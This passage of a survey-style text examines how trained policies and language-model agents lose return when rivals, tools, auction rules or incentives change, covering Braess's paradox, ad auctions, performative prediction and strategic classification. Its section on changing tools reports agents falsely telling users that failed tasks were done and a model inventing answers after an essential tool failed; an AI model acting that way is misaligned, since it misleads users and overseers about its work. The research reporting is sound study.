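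The Go experiments come closer to measuring regret. KataGo wins less than 3% of its games against the adversary, but amateurs can beat the same adversary, so a policy that usually wins against it must exist. Nearly all of KataGo's loss is therefore regret, even though the adversary is much weaker than KataGo by any ordinary standard.

Most of Keppo and colleagues' comparisons cannot separate losses caused by a poorly adapted strategy from losses caused by a fall in the attainable return. A rival that cares only about current profit is no more skilful than a patient one, but it makes a stable high price impossible, so part of the other seller's loss is a fall in attainable return. The two effects are also hard to separate when publishing agents meet rivals that run on a different language model. A model that predicts people's behaviour faces a different problem, because people may respond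 to unfamiliar persuaders in ways that its training data never included.

A developer can get some idea of whether a new rival is stronger or just unfamiliar by testing the old and new rivals against the same panel of other opponents. If the developer's policy does worse against the new rival, but the new rival does no better against the panel than the old ones did, unfamiliarity is the likelier explanation, and adding the rival to the training mixture may help. If the new rival also does better against the panel, the developer should expect lower returns even after retraining.

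## When the available actions change

Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that the set of possible actions may grow or shrink as new tools appear. The effect depends on whose actions change. The model can gain an action or lose one, as when a platform stops accepting one kind of advertisement. A rival can gain one, like the bidder in the auction example that could see and match the model's bid. Everyone can also gain the same action at once.

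Many bidding and game-playing policies are neural networks with a fixed list of outputs, one for each action in the training simulation. If such a policy loses an action, its developer can block that output and scale up the other probabilities so they add up to one. If a new action appears, the policy cannot choose it until the developer adds and trains an output for it. If a rival gains an action, the policy may have no input for the rival's new move.

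A language model has no fixed list of actions. It acts by writing text, which can include calls to tools (outside programs such as a calendar or a bidding system). It can use a new tool as soon as someone describes the tool in the prompt, but it can also keep calling a tool that no longer exists.

### Rock-paper-scissors without scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and a model trained by self-play might learn to do this. The organisers then ban scissors for both players. Blocking that output leaves the model playing rock half the time and paper half the time. Nothing now beats paper, so a sensible rival always plays it. The model draws when it plays paper and loses when it plays rock, so it loses an average of half a point per round. The whole loss is regret, because the model would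 draw every round if it always played paper.

Rescaling keeps the old ratio of rock to paper, but that ratio was right only when scissors was available, because rock was worth playing to beat scissors. Training only on the recorded rounds in which nobody chose scissors would not help a model that learns by copying, since the players in those rounds also chose rock half the time. A model that learned from the recorded scores could do better, because the scores show that paper beats rock.

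If the organisers ban scissors for the model alone, always playing paper becomes a mistake, because the rival can answer with scissors every time. The model's safest policy is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which limits its average loss to a third of a point. The rescaled policy is half rock and half paper under either ban.

The table also covers the opposite change, where the organisers allow scissors after a model trained without them has learned to always play paper. The third column gives the policy's average score against the rival that exploits it best, and the last column gives the highest average score that any policy could guarantee.

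| Change | What the trained policy does | Score against the worst rival | Best guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players lose scissors | Half rock, half paper | −1/2 | 0 |
| Only the model loses scissors | Half rock, half paper | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Only the model gains scissors | Always paper | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only the rival gains scissors | Always paper | −1 | −1/3 |
| Both players gain scissors | Always paper | −1 | 0 |

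When only the model gains scissors, its score may not reveal the problem, as with the bidder whose only rival left the auction. If the model and its rival both keep playing paper, the model still draws every round, although it could now win every round by playing scissors.

### A new road that slows everyone down

A new option never lowers the best return available to a person acting alone, because they can ignore it if it doesn't help. In a game, a new option can lower a player's best available return, because other players may use it too. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968.

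In the standard version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. In the new equilibrium, all 4,000 drivers take that route, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, gives a time of 85 minutes for a driver who returns to an old route, so nobody gains by going back.

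| Road | Cars before | Cars after |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| A to End | 2,000 | 0 |
| Start to B | 2,000 | 0 |
| B to End | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| A to B (new) | – | 4,000 |

A predictor trained on the earlier traffic would be wrong by 2,000 cars on every old road, even though none of those roads had changed. A route planner that included only the two old routes would send its user on an 85-minute trip, 20 minutes longer than before. Only 5 of those 20 minutes are regret, because the best available route now takes 80 minutes. The other 15 reflect a fall in the attainable return, and closing the new road would recover them if the drivers then returned to the old equilibrium.

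Testing the new road with a single car would therefore mislead a developer. The test would correctly measure a saving of 25 minutes, but that saving would disappear once other drivers took the road too.

### Policies that can evaluate unfamiliar actions

Giving the policy a description of each available action is one way to avoid a fixed list of outputs. In an early study of this problem, *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) trained policies on one set of actions and tested them on another without further training.

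The method first uses a neural network to summarise each action as a list of numbers, based on observations of what the action does in a neutral setting, such as how a ball bounces off a tool. The policy then scores each available action separately by combining its summary with the current situation, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. It can therefore choose among any number of actions, including ones it has never used.

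The main test was a set of physics puzzles in which the policy places ramps, fans, cannons and other tools to steer a ball to a goal. Jain and colleagues used about half of the 2,111 tools for training and a quarter each for tuning and the final test. For comparison, they trained a standard policy with a fixed set of outputs. In the test, they replaced each tool it chose with the most similar new one. This policy did well in training but poorly with the new tools, because a tool that looks similar overall may differ in the one property that a puzzle requires.

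In one puzzle, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match what the two-stage method achieved immediately. A policy that kept the old network and replaced only its final layer still needed more than a million steps.

The method worked less well as the new tools became less like the old ones. It also depended on giving the policy a different random set of tools in each training episode. When every tool was always available, the policy did better in training and worse in the test, because it came to rely on particular tools.

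None of these tasks involved a rival. Watching a ball bounce off a ramp is enough to predict what the ramp will do in a puzzle, but a new sales tactic's earnings can change once competitors copy it, so they can't be predicted from watching a single firm try it. In strategic settings, the summary of an action would also have to cover how others respond.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

Monopoly is a competitive board game whose rules researchers can easily change. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a simulator that introduces changes unknown to the people who built the players. In one example, Boardwalk, the most expensive property, changes colour. A player may build houses only after acquiring every property of one colour, and Boardwalk normally shares its colour with Park Place. Once Boardwalk has its own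 colour, whoever buys it can build there immediately, so a change that appears cosmetic gives every player a new action.

Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, used GNOME to test a player trained by reinforcement learning. Under the original rules, the player won 69% of games against three identical rule-based opponents. The researchers then changed one rule at a time and ran three tournaments of 10,000 games for each change.

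One rule change nearly removed trading, because players could still agree to trades but had to be in jail to receive the property. This cut the trained player's wins by about a fifth, to roughly 56% of games. Under another rule, tenants paid rent only when the property's owner was in jail. Every action was still available, but buying property had lost most of its purpose, and the trained player's wins fell by 99.9%, to fewer than ten in 10,000 games. Some of that drop may not reflect bad play. Monopoly usually ends when high rents bankrupt all but one player, so when rent was rarely due, many games may have had no winner. The trained player's wins rose by about 5% under another harsh rule, which charged players $500 for passing Go.

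A game-playing program that keeps an explicit model of the rules can correct it during play. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a program that predicts the result of each turn and treats any mismatch as a sign of a rule change. If a player with $500 pays a jail fine that should be $50 and has $477 left, the program infers that the fine is now $23. It then plans ahead using the corrected rules. It can also discover some new actions by watching its rivals use them.

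| Kind of change | Example | Wins with adaptation | Wins without |
|---|---|---|---|
| New action | Choosing to stay in jail for a fee | 83% | 76% |
| New interaction | Lending money to another player | 90% | 73% |
| New relation between properties | Having to build evenly across a colour group | 82% | 68% |

The benefit was smallest for new actions, where the gap of 7 points was not much larger than the standard deviation of the results (5 to 6 points). The version without adaptation still won most of its games, partly because some of the changes had little effect on play. The program also does not model its opponents' strategies, so it can learn what a rival's new action does, but not how often the rival will use it or how the other players will adjust their play.

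### Language models whose tools change

Renaming, replacing or removing a tool changes the actions available to a language model. Most experiments on such changes include no rivals, so they mainly test whether the model detects the change and responds to it.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to use tools for calculations and simple geographical queries. One version learned by copying example solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. After training, the researchers changed the tools. The table shows the resulting change in the copying version's accuracy, in percentage points.

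| Change | Before this training | After copying ordinary examples | After copying examples, 30% of them altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| A tool's reply directs the model to a different tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| The model must use the tools in reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| An essential tool fails and has no substitute (share of cases in which the model admits it cannot do the task) | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

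Copying ordinary examples made the model more fragile than it had been before training, although it also had more accuracy to lose. In the last row, the model no longer had an action that the task required. It almost always made up an answer, since every example it had copied ended in success.

The altered examples included renamed tools, redirections and fatal errors, similar to the changes in three of the four tests. They did not include reversed dependencies, and the test with that change still had the largest drop. This suggests that the training mostly prepared the model for the kinds of change it had seen.

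The version trained by reinforcement learning handled renamed tools and redirections better. It often switched to a new tool that combined several steps into one. But it also did badly when the order of the tools was reversed. When an essential tool failed, the model usually acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest it did this because every training task had a solution, so training never rewarded the model for declining to answer.

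Agents can also do worse when they gain tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tool servers that change over several rounds. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, slightly more than merging existing tools did (0.90). Unlike the drivers in Braess's example, these agents had no rivals whose use of the new option could hurt them. If the tasks and the old tools stayed the same, the attainable return could not have fallen, so the lower scores were regret.

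Agents often do well when a failure is obvious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that most models recover reliably from tool errors, timeouts and garbled replies. The paper's tests did not include new versions of a tool, which may accept an outdated request without reporting an error.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent language models on this silent kind of change. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field to "guests". If the agent uses the old name for its next meeting, the service accepts the request but stores a meeting with no participants.

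When the documentation fully explained the current version, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, while agents that had used the old version succeeded in 26–49%. The experienced agents rarely looked anything up, even when the new field name was in the tool description. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the description and wrote: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In all but one of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

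More experience with the old version made the problem worse. In a related set of tasks, agents succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task with that version, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Only the record of past successes in the agents' prompts had changed, not their training. A long log of simulated play in an agent's memory could therefore have a similar effect, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

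Models can also keep using actions they learned in training after those actions become outdated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which language models used outdated functions 25–38% of the time. Supplying the current documentation helps, but models do not always follow it.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, telling agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised the rate to 99% when it came with the request, but lowered the rate to 29% when it was in the general instructions at the start, because agents followed it on the first task and ignored it on the next. The instruction also failed when the documentation did not contain the answer.

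The most dependable remedy was to have agents check, after each request, what the service had stored. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% when the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The check works because the stored record shows at once whether the request succeeded. A bidder or seller using a new action often has no such record, since the result depends on rivals who may take weeks to respond.

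## When market rules and conditions change

Even when a policy faces the same rivals, with the same goals and options, it may need to act differently if the market changes how it rewards each action. The allocation rule determines who gets the item or the top place, and what they pay. Demand determines how much winning is worth, and costs determine how much of that is left as profit. Information determines which situations a participant can tell apart and respond to differently.

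Suppose a publisher can lightly edit a web page for $5 or rewrite it for $20. The top place in the search results brings 1,000 visitors worth 10 cents each, or $100 in total. A light edit wins the top place 30% of the time and a rewrite 60%, so a light edit earns 0.3 × $100 − $5 = $25 on average and a rewrite earns $40. An agent trained in these conditions learns to rewrite every page. In the table, one condition changes at a time and the rivals' behaviour stays the same.

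| Conditions | Light edit | Rewrite | Attainable return | Regret from always rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $25 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Demand: 400 visitors | $7 | $4 | $7 | $3 |
| Costs: a rewrite costs $40 | $25 | $20 | $25 | $5 |
| Allocation rule: light edits win 50%, rewrites 55% | $45 | $35 | $45 | $10 |
| Information: the publisher can tell which pages a rewrite will help | $25 | $40 | $47.50 | $7.50 |

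Under the new allocation rule, the agent's return falls by only $5, but its regret is $10 because the attainable return has gone up. In the last row, rewrites win 90% of the time on half of the pages and 30% on the rest. A publisher who can tell the two kinds of page apart would earn more by rewriting the first and lightly editing the second. The agent still earns $40, so nobody could tell from its results that it could now earn more.

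If both edits were free, a fall in demand would shrink their returns by the same proportion, so rewriting would still be the right choice and the agent would have no regret.

### Training agents to win a search ranking

Mordo and colleagues tested a change of allocation rule on agents that write real documents. In each game, five agents start with the same short document about a search query. They revise their documents at the same time, and a ranking program then ranks the results. The agents see the ranking but not the program or its scores, and the top-ranked agent wins the round. The researchers used 450 queries for training and 50 for testing, and ran one 30-round game for each test query. Five equally good agents would each win 20% of rounds.

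A model makes static data by writing five revisions of its own document for each query, with no rivals. Five copies of the model make dynamic data by playing a 30-round game for each query. In both cases, the best- and worst-ranked documents become a training pair. Mordo and colleagues kept only one round from each game, the third or fourth, to make the datasets the same size. The dynamic training data therefore include nothing from later in the competition.

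Both datasets feed a training method called direct preference optimisation. For a prompt x, a higher-ranked document w and a lower-ranked document l, training reduces the loss

−log σ( β [ log(π(w|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(l|x)) ] ).

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model writes a document, π is the same probability for the model in training, β is a constant (0.1 in this study), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The loss falls when training raises the probability of w more than that of l, relative to the original model. The researchers used a variant that weights some pairs more than others.

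The ranking program affects this formula only by determining which document is w and which is l. If another program would reverse their order, the pair trains the model to write the document that program ranks lower.

Mordo and colleagues trained four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each and studied Mistral in most detail because it had done worst before training. A "listwise" prompt shows an agent the full rankings from the last two rounds, and a "pairwise" prompt shows it two documents and their ranks over the last three rounds. The table gives the share of rounds each trained agent won against rivals without this training.

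| Model and data | Prompt | Against copies of its own base model | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | Pairwise | 29% | 29% |
| Mistral, static | Listwise | 58% | 29% |
| Mistral, dynamic | Pairwise | 71% | 36% |
| Mistral, dynamic | Listwise | 75% | 60% |
| Gemma, dynamic | Listwise | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen, dynamic | Listwise | 49% | 33% |
| Llama, dynamic | Listwise | 59% | 24% |

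With the listwise prompt, training on dynamic data raised Mistral's win rate against other models from 29% to 60%. The agent trained on static data won 50% of first rounds but only 22% of last rounds, while the agent trained on dynamic data won 68% and 66%. The model seems to have learned from static data what the ranking program rewards, which gave it a head start until its rivals learned the same thing from the rankings. Human judges also rated the trained agents' first-round documents as more relevant than an untrained rival's, so the early lead did not come only from exploiting quirks of the program.

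Practice with the test format may explain part of the advantage of dynamic data. The dynamic documents came from prompts like those in the test, while the static revisions came from a prompt without any earlier rankings. With the pairwise prompt, dynamic data raised the win rate against other models by only 7 points.

After the same kind of training, Llama won 24% of rounds against other models, no more than its best untrained rival did. Each model generated its own dynamic data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Llama learned less from its data or produced less useful data. The researchers also left many training settings at their defaults, and other settings might have suited Llama better.

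The best agent's win rate fell from 75% to 60% when it faced other models instead of copies of its own model. The drop could be because the rivals were unfamiliar or because they were stronger, since the agent's base model, Mistral, was the weakest of the four before training. The number of rivals mattered less. The agent won 72% of rounds against one copy of its base model and 65% against either four or seven copies, when chance would give 50%, 20% and 12.5%.

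### Changing the ranking program

The agents in that table trained and competed under the unsupervised version of E5, a neural network that converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how similar their numbers are to the query's. Mordo and colleagues also tested the best Mistral agent under three other ranking programs: a supervised version of E5; Contriever, a neural network that works in a similar way; and Okapi BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They also trained a second Mistral agent under Contriever. The opponents in all these tests were other models.

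| Ranking program in the test | Agent trained on unsupervised E5 | Agent trained on Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised E5 | 60% | 50% |
| Supervised E5 | 27% | 44% |
| Contriever | 28% | not reported |
| Okapi BM25 | 29% | 58% |

Mordo and colleagues conclude that their agents transfer effectively, because the agents usually won significantly more rounds than the best untrained rival. But the first agent's lead was small. It won 27% of rounds under supervised E5, compared with 20% for its best rival, and its lead under Contriever (28% against 25%) was not statistically significant. And beating untrained rivals doesn't show that a policy is close to the best response.

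Measuring regret requires the best response under each new program, or at least an agent retrained on it. The researchers did not retrain agents for supervised E5 or Okapi, so the exact regret is unknown. But the two agents' results give lower bounds, because both agents use the same base model and faced the same kind of competition. Under Okapi, the Contriever-trained agent won 58% of rounds, so a win rate of at least 58% was attainable. The E5-trained agent won 29%, so its regret was at least 29 percentage points. Under supervised E5, its regret was at least 17 points.

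Under unsupervised E5, the Contriever-trained agent can be compared directly with an agent trained there, and its regret is 10 points or more. With only 50 test games, chance could explain this gap and perhaps the 17-point one, but probably not a 29-point gap. No such comparison is available under Contriever itself, so the first agent's fall from 60% to 28% there could be regret, or it could occur because Contriever leaves any agent less room to outdo its rivals.

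The damage also didn't depend on how much the new program differed from the old one. The two versions of E5 are close relatives, yet the first agent did as badly under supervised E5 as under Okapi, which works in a completely different way. Mordo and colleagues suggest that some ranking programs provide training signals that generalise better than others. They trained agents on only two programs, which is too few to show what makes a program good to train on.

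### The move to first-price advertising auctions

Online display advertising is a real example of a rule change. Most exchanges used to run second-price auctions. Several large ones began introducing or testing first-price auctions in 2017, and almost all major display auctions had switched by 2020, according to *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020).

Bidding full value, the best policy under second-price rules, earns nothing under first-price rules, because the winner pays exactly what the item is worth to it. In the paper's example, an advertising slot is worth $10 to one bidder and the next-highest bid is $1. A $10 bid gains $9 under the second-price rule but nothing under the first-price rule, where a bidder who knew the rival's bid could offer $1.01 and gain $8.99. The best attainable return falls by only a cent, so nearly all of the loss is regret. The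 loss is larger than in the worked example, where the model lost a quarter of its return when the auction switched from first-price to second-price.

The switch from second-price to first-price auctions also means that bidders have to estimate their rivals' bids, which they did not need to do before, as *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) explains. Training only under second-price rules does not reward a policy for learning how rivals bid, even if the data record it.

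Publishers on one exchange switched auction formats at different times, which let Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, compare the prices of publishers that had switched with those of publishers that had not. Prices jumped considerably right after a switch, which suggests that bidders did not lower their bids enough. Prices generally returned to their old level after about 60 days.

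Prices may have come back down because bidders gradually learned the new rule. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) tested this explanation with individual bids from another platform, which switched in early 2019 after announcing the date widely. Prices there also rose and returned to their old level after about five weeks. The study followed advertisements that the same bidder kept showing in the same place on the same web page, from one month before the switch to three months after.

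The old auctions revealed what each slot was worth, because bidders had a reason to bid their full value. For the new ones, Alcobendas and Zeithammer assumed that each bidder preferred its actual bid, b, to any lower bid, b′. If G is the chance of winning, this means that G(b)(v − b) ≥ G(b′)(v − b′), and so

v ≥ [G(b)b − G(b′)b′] / [G(b) − G(b′)].

Suppose a bidder who used to bid $10 now bids $9.50. That bid wins 60% of the time, while a bid of $7 would win 50% of the time. Bidding $9.50 makes sense only if the slot is worth at least (5.70 − 3.50)/0.10 = $22. The earlier bids indicate that it is worth $10, so the bidder is paying too much. It earns an average of 30 cents per auction and could earn $1.50 by bidding $7.

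Bids in the actual data fell by only about 5% on average. For the typical advertisement, bidders behaved as if the switch had made each slot at least 30% more valuable. After three months, bids were still too high for about three quarters of the advertisements and showed no downward trend. Prices must therefore have come down for some other reason, perhaps because bidders adjusted on new advertisements or because other bidders changed their strategies. Alcobendas and Zeithammer caution that their sample covers only long-running advertisements with many bids, which may have received less attention than others.

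These bidders were real companies' advertising platforms, and there is no evidence that they trained on strategically generated data, so the episode is not direct evidence of how such training fails. It does show that a rule change can be costly even for bidders with advance notice and access to new results, neither of which a policy frozen after deployment can use.

A simulator could also mispredict the effect of such a switch if its bidders have the wrong goal. Under standard assumptions, first- and second-price auctions bring sellers the same average revenue. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* examines bidders who maximise return on investment, (v − p)/p for a slot worth v at price p, because advertisers often judge their bidding platforms by this ratio. Second-price auctions bring in more revenue from these bidders in equilibrium, especially when there are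 few competitors. A simulator with only profit-maximising bidders would not show this difference.

A change in what bidders can observe can also change how they bid. In simulations by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, bidders trained by Q-learning settled on low bids in first-price auctions. When the auctioneer revealed the winning bid after each auction, bidding became more competitive. A policy trained against the low bids would then face higher bids from rivals, even though the payment rule and the rivals' goals had not changed.

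### Models trained in simulated economies

Economists use simulators called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These describe households and firms that plan ahead and respond to prices and government policy. The agents usually react to the whole market rather than to particular rivals, but their behaviour still depends on incentives. A researcher can change a policy, solve the model again and generate data from the new equilibrium.

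Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, used such simulators to test neural networks under new policy rules and under shocks five standard deviations in size. The networks had learned to predict an economy's next state from its current state and the latest random shocks. With each variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, typical errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 in familiar conditions. The networks that fit complex patterns most easily were the least reliable outside their training data, with errors of 3 to 4 under the extreme shocks.

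The networks' predictions suffered most when a new policy rule pushed the economy into states that were rare or absent in training, as with changes to government spending, unemployment benefits and a carbon tax. In these cases, networks of the same design, trained on the same amount of data but from a wider range of policies and shocks, had errors 10 to 280 times smaller. When the new rule kept the economy within a narrower range than before, the original networks already predicted well, so the wider training data could improve them little.

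Xu also shows when a model could handle a new rule without new data. Suppose the next state is G(x, a, ε), where x is the current state, a is the policy action and ε is a random shock. A model that has learned G separately can replace the old rule for choosing a with the new one, but a model that has learned only how x leads to the next state has the old rule built into its predictions. This separation works for quantities such as the stock of machinery, which earlier decisions have already fixed. It generally fails for prices and spending, because these depend on the policies people expect. Predicting them requires solving the economic model again under the new rule.

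These experiments measure prediction error, not regret, so they don't show how much a decision maker would lose by relying on a poor forecast. The same kind of simulator generated both the training data and the correct answers. A real economy could differ from the simulator under every policy, and broader simulated data would not fix that.

Other recent work provides less evidence on changed rules. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a model on about 90% simulated and 10% real data, so that the few hundred available quarters of real data can influence the model from the start. This may correct some of the simulator's errors, but the Lucas critique still applies to the real data.

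*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to train a language model to set economic policy in some simulators and then test it in others. The paper leaves the results blank.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated households' behaviour on real survey data. The distribution of the households' spending overlaps the real one by 94.9%, and the model's forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. Its response to a change in government borrowing matched only some of the short-run effects in a standard economic model. The accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of new policies, because its households copy decisions that people made under old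 ones.

The simulated workers in Karten, Li and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025) do adjust. Language models play up to 100 workers, who choose how many hours to work, and a planner, who sets taxes. Without further training, the workers respond to each new tax schedule using the results recorded in their prompts, and take about 120 steps to settle. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, it achieved 62% of the best possible social welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps. With short intervals, the planner judged each tax before the workers had finished responding to it. Advertising exchanges face the same problem when they test a new payment rule for a few weeks, since Alcobendas and Zeithammer found that bidders were still far from a good response after three months.

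## When deploying the model changes people's incentives

In the earlier examples, incentives changed because of something outside the model, such as a departing rival or a new payment rule. Deploying the model can also change incentives by itself. Once a bank lends according to a score, applicants gain by raising that score, and they soon behave differently from the applicants in the training data. This is a performative shift, a change in the data caused by deploying the model. It is also a case of the Lucas critique in which the model is the new policy.

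### Strategic classification

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a college could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who knew this could cheaply buy a roomful of books that nobody would read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. The Contestant sees the rule and can change an applicant's features, at a cost, before the decision. The Contestant wants acceptance at a low cost, while the Jury wants to accept the applicants whose original features qualified them.

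Suppose the college wants applicants whose homes had at least 50 books, a book costs $2, and a place is worth $100 to a family. If the college asks for 50 books, any family that owns even one will buy the rest. If it asks for 99, a family with 50 books will spend $98 on 49 more, but a family with 49 won't buy the books it needs because they would cost $100, as much as the place is worth. The college then accepts the right applicants, but many of them have to buy books they don't want.

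The rule is right only for these incentives. If a place becomes worth $150, every family with at least 25 books will buy enough books to get in.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a near-optimal rule is quick to compute when the cost of a change is one score for the new features minus another for the old ones, as it is for books. For arbitrary costs, finding even a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They also tested their approach on real review-spam data from a Brazilian social network, simulating how the spammers would respond. The approach beat a standard classifier even when the spammers changed little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

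The cost of a change may also depend on how many other people make it. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) points out that books would become more expensive if every family bought them. At $3 a book, a family with 50 books would not pay $147 for 49 more, and the rule would wrongly reject homes with 50 to 65 books. The applicants are then playing a game with one another as well as with the college. Measuring only one family's response would mislead the college, just as sending only one car down the new road would have misled the city in Braess's example. The paper proves that the applicants' game has a single equilibrium if costs rise with the square of the change, any two applicants harm each other equally, and the total harm is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes.

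### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account that includes strategic classification as a special case. Its main concept is the distribution map D(φ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters φ. Ordinary training picks the φ with the lowest average loss on fixed data. When deployment changes the data, the relevant quantity is the performative risk, which is the average loss of φ on D(φ).

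Suppose a website forecasts the average resale price of a concert ticket, and sellers consider the forecast when setting their prices. If the site predicts φ dollars, the average price is 10 + 0.5φ. With no forecast (φ = 0), tickets sell for $10 on average, so a model trained on those sales predicts $10. Once the site publishes that forecast, the average rises to $15. After the site retrains the model and publishes the new forecast of $15, the average rises to $17.50. The table continues the sequence and shows what happens if sellers respond more strongly, so that the average is 10 + 1.2φ.

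| Times trained | Forecast if the average is 10 + 0.5φ | Forecast if the average is 10 + 1.2φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $22.00 |
| 3 | $17.50 | $36.40 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $53.68 |
| 10 | $19.98 | $259.59 |

With the weaker response, each round halves the remaining error, and the forecast approaches $20. A forecast of $20 produces an average price of $20, so retraining would leave the forecast unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With the stronger response, each round makes the error 20% larger, and the forecast grows without limit. Yet in both columns, every new model fits its own training data perfectly.

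Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move when φ changes by one unit. The loss function has minimum curvature γ in φ, and its slope can change by at most β when φ or the data change by one unit. For the squared loss (y − φ)², the slope is 2(φ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the limit is 1. A response of 0.5 is below the limit, and 1.2 is above it.

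The theorem doesn't cover responses that jump. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a traffic jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is 50% or more. A prediction of 100% leaves the road clear, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Drivers then return and cause a jam, and the next model predicts 100% again. No stable prediction exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice.

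A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account the model's own effect on the data. A stable model isn't always optimal. For the ticket site, a forecast of $20 is both stable and optimal if the forecast affects only the average price and not the spread of prices around it. If the forecast also affects the spread, the stable and optimal forecasts can differ.

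Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a loan. Suppose a bank predicts that applicants with steady jobs will repay with probability 50% + φ and other applicants with probability 50% − φ. A higher predicted probability gets the applicant a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier, so the true probabilities are 60% + φ/4 for applicants with steady jobs and 40% − φ/4 for the others.

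| Model | Steady job: predicted / actual | No steady job: predicted / actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (φ = 13.3 points) | 63.3% / 63.3% | 36.7% / 36.7% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal (φ = 20 points) | 70% / 65% | 30% / 35% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model's probabilities are wrong by 5 points, but its error is lower because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes their behaviour more predictable. The exaggeration also makes applicants without steady jobs less likely to repay. Minimising performative risk can therefore harm the people whose behaviour the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model.

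Researchers tested retraining on real credit records for 18,357 people, with simulated applicants who could alter three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly to the model, but never settled when they responded strongly.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The theory doesn't determine how strongly people respond to a model. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi, with people using their own phones for real payments.

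Many Kenyan lenders set credit limits using records of how applicants use their phones. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that collected similar records and paid weekly rewards. They recruited 1,557 people to keep the app for about 16 weeks.

In some weeks, the reward did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single actions, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The random rewards showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The researchers assumed that moving from a normal level x̄ to a new level x costs a person ½c(x − x̄)², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If a rule pays β per unit, the person's best response is

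x = x̄ + β/c.

Ordinary regression chooses a base payment α and a weight β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx̄)², where y is the payment that the person should receive. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x̄ + β/c))².

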